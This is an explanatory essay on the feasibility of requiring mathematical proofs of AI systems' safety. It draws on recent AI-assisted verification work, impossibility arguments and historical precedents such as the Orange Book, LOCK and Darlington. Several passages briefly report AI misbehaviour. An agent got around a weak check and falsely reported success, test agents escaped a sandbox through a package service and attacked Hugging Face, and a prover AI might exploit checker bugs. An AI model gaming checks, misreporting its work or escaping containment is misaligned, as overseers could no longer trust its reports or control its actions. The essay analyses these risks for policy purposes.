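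Proofs about existing systems were harder. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that their small model, trained on seL4's proofs, proved 51.67% of 660 other theorems from the project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) showed two general-purpose reasoning models attempting an seL4 theorem. Both identified the project but failed to use one of its specialized proof commands correctly.

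By July 2026, Kan and colleagues had used Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, to prove all 4,257 lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) in the core of Iris, a system for reasoning about programs in which several tasks share memory. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas in a set about Rust's standard libraries. It worked on one lemma at a time. After it wrote a proof, a proof checker either accepted it or returned the step that failed, and the agent tried again, up to 30 times. Other checks prevented it from leaving gaps, dropping lemmas or adding an assumption that made a lemma trivial. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of theorems on mostly easier problems.

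Human experts had already written the statements of these lemmas, which is a large part of designing a proof. The Iris proofs had also been public for years, so the model may have seen many of them in training. Kan and colleagues also included 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported to an unfinished Lean version of Iris. The agent proved those too, but it could still have learned from the original proofs.

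A project at MIT is stronger evidence because the researchers started without a finished proof to imitate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, an operating-system kernel used in teaching. It has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed for verification. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel running on a detailed model of the processor, including interrupts and power failures. It is about 1.6 million lines long, eight times the length of the seL4 proof, but no person has to read it because a program checks it.

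The work took 102 days from the initial idea. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is a little over half a person-year, or roughly 1/20 to 1/35 of the effort estimated for seL4. The comparison is rough, since the two teams proved different things and the MIT researchers could build on Iris and an existing processor model. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), in which AI agents wrote and verified security software, similarly estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of about 20 to 40.

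Smaller projects have become cheap enough for one person. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a compiler proof that its author, who had never used a language model for this kind of proof, developed with Claude Code in five days on a single subscription. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent turned a proof written on paper into about 2,000 lines that a computer could check, for around $140 in model usage.

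People still have to decide what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. For *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, human reviewers focused on whether the formal statements matched the original paper, because the proof checker verified the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made verification economical, but concedes that making proofs less expensive has not by itself reduced the work needed to trust them.

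Every proof can succeed even when the specification contains a mistake. In one case from *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent swapped two fields in the part of a secure-connection program that creates encryption keys, and every proof still passed. An ordinary test with OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, exposed the mistake. The program completed the opening exchange, but the first encrypted message failed.

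The xv6 proof also has gaps, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich list. They proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of several error messages, but a system that printed nothing would also satisfy this theorem. They have not proved that one program cannot leak data to another. Still, the process uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official processor model that the proof relied on.

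### Proving what an AI produces and proving how it behaves

Claude wrote most of the xv6 proof, but nobody had to prove anything about Claude itself, and the same is true of the model that translates C into Rust. The competition results are about a network's own behavior, but they cover only networks much smaller and simpler than Claude.

A verification requirement would therefore be far more practical if it applied to what AI systems produce. A government could soon demand proofs for AI-written operating systems or encryption software at a cost many companies could bear, but it could not get comparable proofs about the frontier models that write them.

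That approach works only for products that have a specification and that someone can check before use. A kernel meets both conditions, but a chatbot's advice to a patient meets neither, since nobody can formally specify good advice and the patient reads it before anyone can check it.

Proofs about what an agent produces also don't cover what it does while working. An agent in *The Prover Is the Judge* got around a weak check and reported success. Kan and colleagues had a proof checker to reject any false lemma, but the checker could not stop Claude Code from deleting files on the computer it was using, so they added an ordinary filter that blocks file-deleting commands.

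## What would a proof leave uncertain?

A verification requirement faces hard problems in deciding what to prove, modeling the world, and making sure that the proof applies to the machine in use. The best-known objection, that mathematics rules out proofs of safety for advanced AI, is weaker than it sounds and less serious than these problems.

### Rice's theorem and harmful programs

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of a program's behavior, such as stopping on every input. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has it. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. The theorem applies only to behavior, so a procedure can still decide whether a program has more than 100 lines.

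In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. They start from Turing's proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. They then suppose that a perfect harm checker exists, and construct a program that runs another program, T, sealed off from the world, then harms people if and only if T stops. A checker that could always tell whether the whole program is harmful could therefore always tell whether T stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

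The Collatz conjecture is the unproven claim that you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeating a simple rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Suppose a delivery robot searches for a loop of numbers that never reaches 1, and drives into the nearest crowd if it finds such a loop. Nobody knows whether this robot is dangerous, because nobody knows whether such a loop exists.

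Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from arbitrary programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment, and that the best anyone can hope for is a small but nonzero error rate. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling, but they think a machine under such restrictions could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

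The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied a month later with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Likewise, engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and they could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. CSER accepts that complex programs may still be very hard to predict in practice.

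CSER's reply works especially well for a verification requirement because the regulator would never need a general procedure. The developer submits one system with one proof, and checking that proof always finishes. The robot that searches for a Collatz loop would not get approval, whether or not it is dangerous.

The price is that the rule must reject some safe systems. Suppose every safe program had a proof of its safety. Then a computer could search through all possible proofs while also running the program on every possible input, looking for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed eventually, which would decide safety for every program. Since that is impossible, some safe programs have no proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, therefore recommend designing a system around its proof from the start. (Π₁ is logicians' notation for a claim about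 every case, and Σ₁ for a claim that some case exists.)

These theorems concern idealized computers with unlimited memory. They don't rule out checking every state of a real computer, but just 1,000 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰¹ states, which is too many to check in practice.

A newer version of the objection concerns AI that changes itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a fixed system may be certifiable, but argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will remain safe after its next modification. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a new proof before each modified version is used, but an AI that learns continually from its users would then have to wait for a proof after every update.

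### Can an AI be safe, trusted and generally intelligent?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of these properties, which they define as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

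In the simplest version of Panigrahy and Sharan's proof, an AI system, A, judges whether programs always stop. The proof uses a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "G always stops", G goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other answer or declines to answer, G stops at once.

If A is safe, it can't answer "G always stops", because giving that answer would make it false. So A does something else, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this argument and conclude that G always stops, but A can never give that answer. A is therefore not an AGI by the paper's definition. Training A to recognize G wouldn't help, because someone could write another such program for the new version of A.

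The result depends heavily on a definition of AGI that excludes any system that misses a single problem. A system that could cure every disease wouldn't qualify if it couldn't answer this one question about its own answers. By the same standard, a person who never makes a false claim isn't generally intelligent either. If someone asks such a person, Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to stay silent. A bystander who trusts her can work out that she won't answer "no", but she can't give that answer herself.

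The definition of trust also gives the human an advantage by letting the human assume that A is safe. Without that assumption, the human has proved only that G always stops if A is safe. An AI system that could give conditional answers could prove that too.

Loosening the definition of safety makes less difference. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that gives probabilities, and they call it safe if those probabilities are within 0.25 of the truth. If such a system always finishes, there is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system never gives an answer.

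But both senses of safety concern false claims rather than harm, so an AI that gave a terrorist accurate instructions for a weapon would count as safe. Under a verification requirement, a developer would have to prove something else, such as that a controller keeps an electricity grid within its limits, and the controller wouldn't need to solve puzzles about itself. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns worst cases and that more relaxed definitions may allow all three properties together.

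### Writing down what counts as harm

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest building AI systems from parts that provably have the desired property, rather than verifying arbitrary systems. One of their designs adds a filter to a model. A "judge function" takes each input and output and returns true or false. If it rejects an output, the filter substitutes a default output that the judge accepts. Provided the model always finishes running, the combined system provably never gives an output that the judge rejects, no matter how large the model is. The speed limiter from earlier sections works much the same way.

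Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge function. A judge function for a speed limit takes one line, but there is no agreed formal definition of "does not harm people".

Harm is hard to specify partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. A vaccine that saves a thousand lives and causes one death has harmed someone. A specification that forbids all harm would rule out the vaccine, but one that forbids only net harm might let an AI sacrifice one person to save several. The specification must also set an acceptable level of risk, because any moving robot has some chance of hitting somebody.

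Harm can also depend on facts outside the system. A genuine photograph of a flood misleads people if someone posts it with the wrong date. Software can send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an undiscovered bug in another company's database. To prove that this will never happen, a developer would need an exact description of every system the software might contact, including bugs that nobody has found.

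Even a good judge of single outputs can miss harm that builds up over time. Melo and colleagues warn that their guarantee may no longer hold when developers run a language model in a loop to create an agent. An agent might send someone a thousand emails that are each polite but together amount to harassment.

Narrower properties are much easier to write down. For example:

- A login system never admits anyone without the right credentials.
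- An AI chip stops working after a set date.
- An agent never deletes files outside its own folder.
- A DNA synthesis machine never makes a sequence on a given list.

A simple specification for the DNA machine would be:

for every order x, if x contains a listed sequence, the machine refuses x.

Proving that the machine won't make any listed sequence requires no knowledge of biology, since the machine only has to compare strings of letters. But the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, and the proof can't show that the list is complete.

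Supporters can fairly reply that every approach to safety, including testing, needs some standard of harm. But testers can show people a particular output and ask whether it is harmful. A proof requires a definition of harm that covers every case in advance, in a form a computer can use. Narrow specifications avoid this problem and can still block particular routes to disaster, such as synthesizing a known virus, but proving that a system meets them doesn't prove that it is safe.

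### Modeling brakes, bodies and minds

A proof about physical harm also needs a world model. Critics argue that nobody can build an adequate one for the most worrying dangers, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. Even with such rules, the prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions.

Engineers have used formal methods on space missions without claiming to model everything. For instance, they used a formal tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool gave them a guarantee about bugs in the code but not about the landing, which also depended on the hardware and conditions on Mars.

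A complete model of how a new virus affects people would be far harder to build, because it might have to follow the virus through a human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, whereas the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers are also far from having the data they would need. A Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about a million times as much. The developer of a chatbot also doesn't know whose brain to model, because a user might forward its answer to anyone.

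Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that using a world model still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches reality. He maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users and likes formal verification, but thinks some of its supporters promise too much. He would rather researchers list the threats that concern them and ask directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

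His example from biology is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should make only sequences that provably can't harm humans. He likens this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what all human DNA does, and he mentions the recent discovery of RNA in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for unknown reasons.

Supporters reply that physicists already have a complete account of the fundamental laws behind everyday events. Engineers have built models and design rules on those laws, and researchers are translating some of this knowledge into the proof language Lean. Supporters also say that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. Tegmark and Omohundro want engineers to design systems that people can prove safe, and software, chips and cryptography are promising places to start.

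The appeal to fundamental physics doesn't help much. Even if the laws are complete, nobody can work out from them alone how a virus will affect a patient, and engineers routinely fill such gaps with measurements. The point about design is much stronger, because a safety proof often needs only a bound, not an exact prediction.

For example, suppose the delivery robot is moving at 30 kilometers per hour, or about 8.3 meters per second, and its brakes reduce its speed by at least 4 meters per second every second. It will then stop within

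8.3² / (2 × 4) ≈ 8.7 meters.

The proof doesn't require a model of every molecule in the brake pads. If ice reduces the braking to 1 meter per second every second, the robot needs about 35 meters to stop and the proof no longer applies. But engineers can measure the brakes in bad weather and keep the robot indoors when it's icy. They have no comparable way to bound what an unknown virus will do to a body, or what a persuasive message will do to its readers.

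Another option is to use AI mainly to write formally verified software. Hatfield-Dodds supports this but doubts that it could replace work on the safety of general AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written programs at many tasks. A user could also turn an AI tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks the tool what to do next and feeds its answers to a robot.

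### From the model to the machine

Even within a computer, a proof can apply to a slightly different system from the one that runs. Hatfield-Dodds warns that proofs about neural networks are irrelevant if they treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact. In the speed limiter, for example, 30 − max(0, 30 − x) never exceeds x in exact arithmetic. But a computer using standard 64-bit numbers rounds to about 16 digits, so for a request of 0.1 it returns 0.10000000000000142. The conclusion of a valid proof is therefore false for the robot. This error is harmless, and a prover can allow for rounding, but only if the developer includes it in the model.

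A more serious mismatch occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through a service for fetching software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment on the assumption that the service could only fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send other requests. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on that assumption would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

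Verified programs also depend on other software that may be unverified. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a discussion that bumbledraven started, concerns two bugs that a verified program's proofs did not cover. One could make the program unavailable, and no specification ruled it out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

Finally, the proof checker may be wrong, which would undermine the plan to accept proofs from an untrusted AI. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the Lean developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

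The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could make the kernel accept any statement, even when people used a separate tool, comparator. Using comparator was the method Lean's developers recommended for checking possibly dishonest proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Another checker, nanoda, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda.

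The developers wrote a fix within about an hour of receiving a report. In September they fixed three more such faults, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) says were found through adversarial testing with AI. An honest developer is unlikely to run into one of these bugs, but an AI trained to get its proofs accepted might look for them. Regulators could reduce the risk by using several independently written checkers and having other AI systems attack them first.

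### What a regulator could conclude

Suppose a regulator receives a certificate for the delivery robot and the checker accepts it. If the checker is sound and the axioms behind the proof are consistent, the regulator may believe exactly this:

in every case that satisfies the stated assumptions, the system as described meets the written specification.

To conclude that the actual robot is safe, the regulator must also believe that the robot matches the description, that the assumptions hold on the street, and that the specification rules out the harms that matter. Kang and Kim stress that a proof depends on conditions like these and can't establish them. The regulator has to rely on inspections, measurements and human judgment instead.

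Suppose, using invented figures, that the regulator sees a 1 in 100,000 chance that the checker or axioms are faulty, a 1 in 100 chance that the robot differs from its description, a 1 in 20 chance that an assumption fails, and a 1 in 10 chance that the specification misses a serious harm. The chance of at least one problem is at most their sum, about 16%, so the regulator can be at least 84% confident that the robot will not cause serious harm. A perfect checker would barely change that figure, but a specification that missed no serious harm would raise it to 94%.

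## What happened when governments required proofs of computer systems?

In 1983 the US Department of Defense introduced something close to a verification requirement when it published the Orange Book, a manual of security criteria for operating systems. The department reserved the top grade, A1, for products whose makers had proved mathematically that the design was secure. Over the next 15 years manufacturers put dozens of products through evaluation, and only three or four reached A1.

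### Keeping secrets on a shared computer

Early computers usually ran one person's program at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use the same machine at once, which was a problem for armed forces that wanted to keep top-secret and unclassified files on one computer. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts how teams of official attackers broke into one system after another, even after expensive efforts to patch the holes earlier teams had found. In 1972, an expert panel told the US Air Force that the lack of a shared system it could trust was costing it $100 million a year.

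Roger Schell, the officer who had commissioned the panel, reasoned much as supporters of AI proofs do now. Because an evaluator can't try every possible attack, he wanted a mathematical definition of security and a small core program, or security kernel, that an evaluator could check against that definition.

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula supplied the definition that most projects adopted. It has two main rules:

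- No reading up. A user with secret clearance can read secret and unclassified files but not top-secret ones.
- No writing down. A program that is reading a secret file can't write to an unclassified one, in case someone has hidden code in the program that copies secrets.

Few properties are better suited to formal specification, since the military already had similar rules for paper documents. But the rules didn't quite fit real computers. A program that sends documents of every classification to the right printers has to break the second rule, so designers exempted some "trusted" programs and had to check those separately.

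The rules also didn't prevent some leaks. Suppose a program with access to secrets opens an unclassified file, which stops anyone else from changing it. A second program, without clearance, tries to change the file and finds it locked. If "locked" means 1 and "unlocked" means 0, the first program can send the second a secret one digit at a time without breaking either rule. Engineers called such leaks covert channels and found that they couldn't remove them all without making the computer too slow.

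In 1985 John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory described a system that responds to any request by reclassifying every user and file at the lowest level. He claimed that one could prove Bell and LaPadula's central security theorem for this system, even though it protects nothing. MacKenzie and Pottinger note that experts disagree about whether his example refutes the Bell-LaPadula model.

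### What A1 required

The Orange Book's grades ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users control who could see their files and kept records for audits. From B1 upward, the system also had to enforce the military's classification rules. For B3, the maker had to argue convincingly that the design was consistent with a formal model of security. For A1, the maker had to prove this, using software the government had approved for such proofs.

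An A1 developer therefore wrote the security policy in mathematical form and a formal specification of the security-critical software, then proved that the specification was consistent with the policy. The developer also had to analyze covert channels and show how the specification corresponded to the code, but didn't have to prove that correspondence. In the speed limiter example, A1 would have required a proof that min(x, 30) never exceeds 30, but not a proof that the robot's program computes min(x, 30).

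The government had planned a higher grade, A2, that would have required proofs about the code itself. It dropped the idea because such proofs took too long. In one of the few projects that completed one, trained specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day. At that rate, one person would have needed between 8,000 and 25,000 working days to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

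Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem prover, objected to the compromise of verifying a design while a separate team wrote the code, calling it a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, who worked on a provably secure operating system at the research institute SRI, replied that proofs about code are irrelevant if the specification is wrong. He also pointed out that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, its maker would be selling a version three or four releases newer. He wanted to use proofs to find flaws in designs, where he expected them to help most.

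### Who reached A1

No manufacturer needed an A1 rating to sell a computer, even to the government. Companies chose which products to submit and which grade to aim for. The Defense Department hoped they would start at C2 and seek higher grades as demand grew.

A table in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only four were at A1. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) names three A1 products: Honeywell's SCOMP, Gemini's GEMSOS and Boeing's MLS LAN, a local network. MacKenzie and Pottinger add Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. Some products were evaluated more than once, so the four A1 evaluations in Lipner's table may not represent four different products.

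Work on Blacker began in 1984, and the system received its rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Some of that time went into arguments about what the criteria meant. The Orange Book came from a group of people who had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but other people did the evaluations. Lipner describes disputes over which parts of a system counted as "named objects" that needed access controls. Evaluators also insisted on detailed design documents even for the lower grades, and vendors hired contractors to write documents that their programmers never used.

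A1 products also sold badly. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company did no more formal work.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proof and evaluation took years, so a secure product was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Government buyers would ask for strong security, then waive the requirement and buy something newer and cheaper. Low sales raised the price of each unit further. US export controls on systems rated B3 or A1 also reduced sales by shutting out many foreign customers.

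### Why Digital cancelled its secure system

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker, had the technical work largely under control. Its engineers conceived a security kernel for the company's VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. Full trials with outside users began in late 1989 and went well. The formal specification was still unfinished, but the engineers believed the product could earn an A1 rating.

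Digital cancelled the product in 1990 because Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that this made more business sense than selling it at a loss. The VAX model it ran on was nearing the end of its life and was slow and expensive next to newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. Above all, the product was a time-sharing system, and most customers had moved to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these problems but didn't expect to recover the cost.

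Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough buyers. His later history of the Orange Book is partly an account of his own decision, but SCOMP's sales suggest he was right about the market.

### A cautionary tale

By the late 1980s the government had lowered its requirements. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, which need no proof. This worked much better. Manufacturers submitted their standard products, and the features C2 required are now common, though Lipner thinks they might have become common anyway.

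Lipner calls the history a cautionary tale for anyone who wants to mandate better computer security. His main reasons are that the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes it asked for. In a Navy experiment with military email, for example, a system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable. In Lipner's view, researchers had spent years on formal models of a kind of security that few people wanted.

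He also mentions that products evaluated under the Orange Book's international successor, the Common Criteria, held up no better against attackers than other products. But hardly any had been formally verified, so this is evidence against slow, document-heavy evaluations more than against proofs.

### What proofs cost and found in LOCK

The best figures come from LOCK, an operating system funded by the US government and intended to meet or exceed A1. The work ran from 1987 to 1992 and cost about $23 million. The government contract required the developers to record their hours under more than 318 tasks, and Smith, who worked for the company that built LOCK, later sorted those records.

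Programmers spent 64,448 hours designing, writing and testing the security-critical software, which came to 115,887 lines of code. Formal work on the same software added 37,581 hours, an increase of 58%. The team spent 21,635 of those added hours on formal specifications and on lemmas that helped the prover, 9,217 on matching the specifications to the code, and only 6,729 on the proofs and the analysis of covert channels.

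The team still struggled with the proofs. Checking them took so much computing time that one mathematician ran three machines at once, each on a different proof. The team was not sure the prover was sound, but its proofs were too long to check by hand. The mathematicians had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians to read, which also helped them understand better why the design was secure.

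Smith compares how many flaws in LOCK's handling of classified information each activity found:

| Activity | Hours | Share of flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system specifications | 14,866 | 21% |
| Formal specifications and lemmas | 21,635 | 25% |
| Matching specifications to code | 9,217 | 18% |
| Proofs and covert-channel analysis | 6,729 | 25% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 27,395 | 11% |

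The formal work found 68% of these flaws in 47% of the hours. That is a good result, but the comparison is somewhat tilted in its favor because LOCK was a research project that put proofs ahead of testing. When the developers later systematically tested access at different security levels, they found numerous flaws in the same mechanisms. But the team matched only a small part of the code to the specifications, and would probably have found more flaws by matching the rest.

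The proofs were also late. The company couldn't find enough mathematicians to finish the formal work before programming began, and managers feared that a long delay would get the project cancelled. They ran the formal work and the programming in parallel, so the proofs came when the code was essentially complete and testing had started. The flaws they exposed were often in the requirements or the design, which made them harder to fix than the flaws that testing found.

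LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation. The developers had become a small independent company, Secure Computing, and couldn't afford the risk that evaluators would demand expensive revisions. By then, LOCK was also what Smith calls "a solution looking for a problem," because computing had moved away from the time-sharing terminals it was designed for.

### When the requirement misses most of the flaws

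Secure Computing turned LOCK into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes email between secret and unclassified military networks. This took about 18 months of further work before the first installation in 1994, and roughly half of the development effort went into making the system faster and more reliable.

Smith studied the flaws that the developers found during one 90-day period. Only 24 of about 205, or 12% (14% in his abstract), concerned the handling of classified information, the subject of the formal work. The formal team found 39 flaws of any kind, or 19%, with a third to a half of the testers' effort. Most of the other flaws were of kinds that the formal team had not been told to look for, such as those that crashed the system.

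A computer system has to run reliably as well as keep secrets. Smith reports that LOCK, despite its proofs, was too unreliable for serious use, whereas the heavily tested mail guard went into service around the world.

The mail guard was meant to send messages from a secret network to an unclassified one after a person had reviewed them. This violated the rule against writing data to a lower classification level, so the software had to bypass LOCK's protections. The proof still held, but it showed only that the system enforced the rules except where privileged software bypassed them. Customers could learn little about the mail guard's security from the proof until the developers extended the formal policy to describe what the mail guard was supposed to do.

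### Weapons in Britain and a nuclear plant in Canada

Outside the United States, some authorities required formal methods for software whose failure could kill people. In 1991, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Interim Defence Standard 00-55, which required suppliers to use formal specification and proof for safety-critical software in military equipment.

One of the first systems built under it advises a ship's crew on whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes the work. The developers wrote about 150 proofs about the specification, which filled 500 pages, and settled about 9,000 smaller proof tasks for the code. The specification proofs found faults more efficiently than any phase of testing. In the LOCK project, specifications and proofs also did well at finding design flaws.

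The ministry revised the standard in 1997, and in the mid-2000s it moved to one that asks suppliers for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and lets them choose their methods. After making proof compulsory, the government had gone back to accepting other kinds of evidence, even though at least one supplier had shown that it could comply.

In Canada, a regulator used its power to withhold a license. The Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario relied on software in both of its emergency shutdown systems. In the late 1980s, the Atomic Energy Control Board was not satisfied that ordinary testing and review had shown the software to be safe. On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, the board required the plant's owner, Ontario Hydro, to compare the code with its requirements mathematically. One group of engineers wrote the requirements as tables that gave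 the correct output for every combination of conditions. A second group worked out similar tables from the code, and a third checked that the two sets matched.

They did this by hand after the software was finished, while Ontario Hydro waited for permission to run a very expensive plant. The board let the plant operate but required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain and check it more easily. Engineers on the redesign used tables from the start and checked many of them with a theorem prover (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003, *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods in an Industrial Project*).

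Darlington is closer to a verification requirement than the Orange Book is, because the owner couldn't avoid the regulator's demand for analysis by settling for a lower grade. The regulator got the analysis, partly because the software had one narrow job, shutting down the reactor when certain measurements went out of range.

### A driverless train line in Paris

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains, is the best-known success. Its builder, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers start from an abstract specification and add detail in steps until they have a program. At each step they prove that the new version still meets the previous one. The proofs therefore guided the design from the beginning, whereas at Darlington and in much of LOCK they came after the code.

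Jean-Raymond Abrial (2006), the inventor of the B method, reports in *Formal Methods in Industry* that the software had about 86,000 lines of code and required 27,800 proofs. A computer found about 92% of the proofs without help, and people guided it through the rest in about seven person-months. The developers replaced the usual tests of individual program parts with tests of the whole program, all of which succeeded. Abrial had an interest in his method's success, but the line has carried passengers without drivers ever since.

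The engineers also had an unusually simple environment to describe. Trains on line 14 run on a closed track with barriers along the platforms and no other traffic. A property such as "two trains never occupy the same stretch of track" is easy to write down and rules out most of what people fear from a driverless train.

### How far the precedents apply to AI

AI has removed one of the main obstacles in these cases, which was the slow work of specialists who verified a few lines a day. Agents have since helped verify the xv6 kernel. LOCK's records allow a rough estimate of how much this might save. If the 6,729 hours of proofs and covert-channel analysis had cost nothing, the formal work would still have added 48% to the cost of the security-critical software. Lemmas made up 61% of the lines in the team's formal files. If they also took 61% of the hours spent on those files, and those hours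 had cost nothing too, the added cost would have fallen to about 27%. AI could also largely take over matching specifications to code. Removing the cost of that work as well would leave about 13%, for the specifications themselves.

Free proofs would not have saved LOCK or the VAX kernel, though, because both projects spent years building time-sharing systems for customers who then stopped wanting them. AI products change even faster. Faster proofs would help a developer keep up only if regulators could also review the specifications and assumptions faster than the Orange Book's evaluators did.

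A mandatory rule would stop buyers from choosing a cheaper product without a proof, which was one of the Orange Book's problems. But it would also give them more reason to press for exemptions. US agencies waived their own security requirements when the alternative was an outdated computer, and a government might do the same if its hospitals or armed forces were waiting for a better AI system.

These successes are weaker evidence about frontier models than they might seem. People wrote all this software by hand, in at most a few hundred thousand lines, and could say what each part was for. They also had a specification that covered most of what mattered, at least for the trains and the reactor. LOCK is the more worrying precedent for AI, because its specification was precise and its proofs found real flaws, but they still missed about seven-eighths of the product's problems.

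## How long would release be delayed, and what would the delay cost?

The length of the delay would depend on how long researchers take to invent the necessary proof methods, how long each system takes to verify, and how often the developer has to verify it again.

The wait for verification methods could be zero or permanent, depending on what a rule requires developers to prove. A rule about the delivery robot's speed limiter needs no new methods, but nobody can say when developers will be able to prove that a frontier model's commands never injure anyone. Until they can, a rule requiring that proof would block the release of every system it covers, and hiring more regulators wouldn't shorten the delay.

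Verifying a single system can also take months or years. The MIT researchers took 102 days to verify a small operating-system kernel, even with AI agents writing the proof, and Blacker spent five years in evaluation under the Orange Book.

Each update would have to wait for a new proof, since a proof about a network covers only the weights it was written for. Suppose verification takes three months and a developer has an update ready every month. If the regulator can handle only one proof at a time, it will approve four of the twelve updates each year.

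Some of those updates would be safety repairs. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new safety filter for its model Claude Fable 5 after researchers found a way around the old one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that this took less than three weeks. If the company had also needed a proof that took three months, the regulator would have had to choose between leaving the weaker filter in place, withdrawing the model, and exempting urgent repairs from the rule.

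Drafters could avoid much of this delay by requiring proofs only about parts that rarely change. A speed limiter, for example, needs no new proof when the developer updates the model behind it.

### How far behind would approved systems be?

The research organization METR measures models by the length of task they can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a check lasting m months leaves the approved system behind the newest one by a factor of

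2^(m/4).

During a one-year check, the length of tasks the newest models can handle would double three times, increasing by a factor of eight. A model that could handle two-hour tasks when the check began would reach the public when the newest models could handle 16-hour tasks. The factor would be about 1.7 for a three-month check and 64 for a two-year check.

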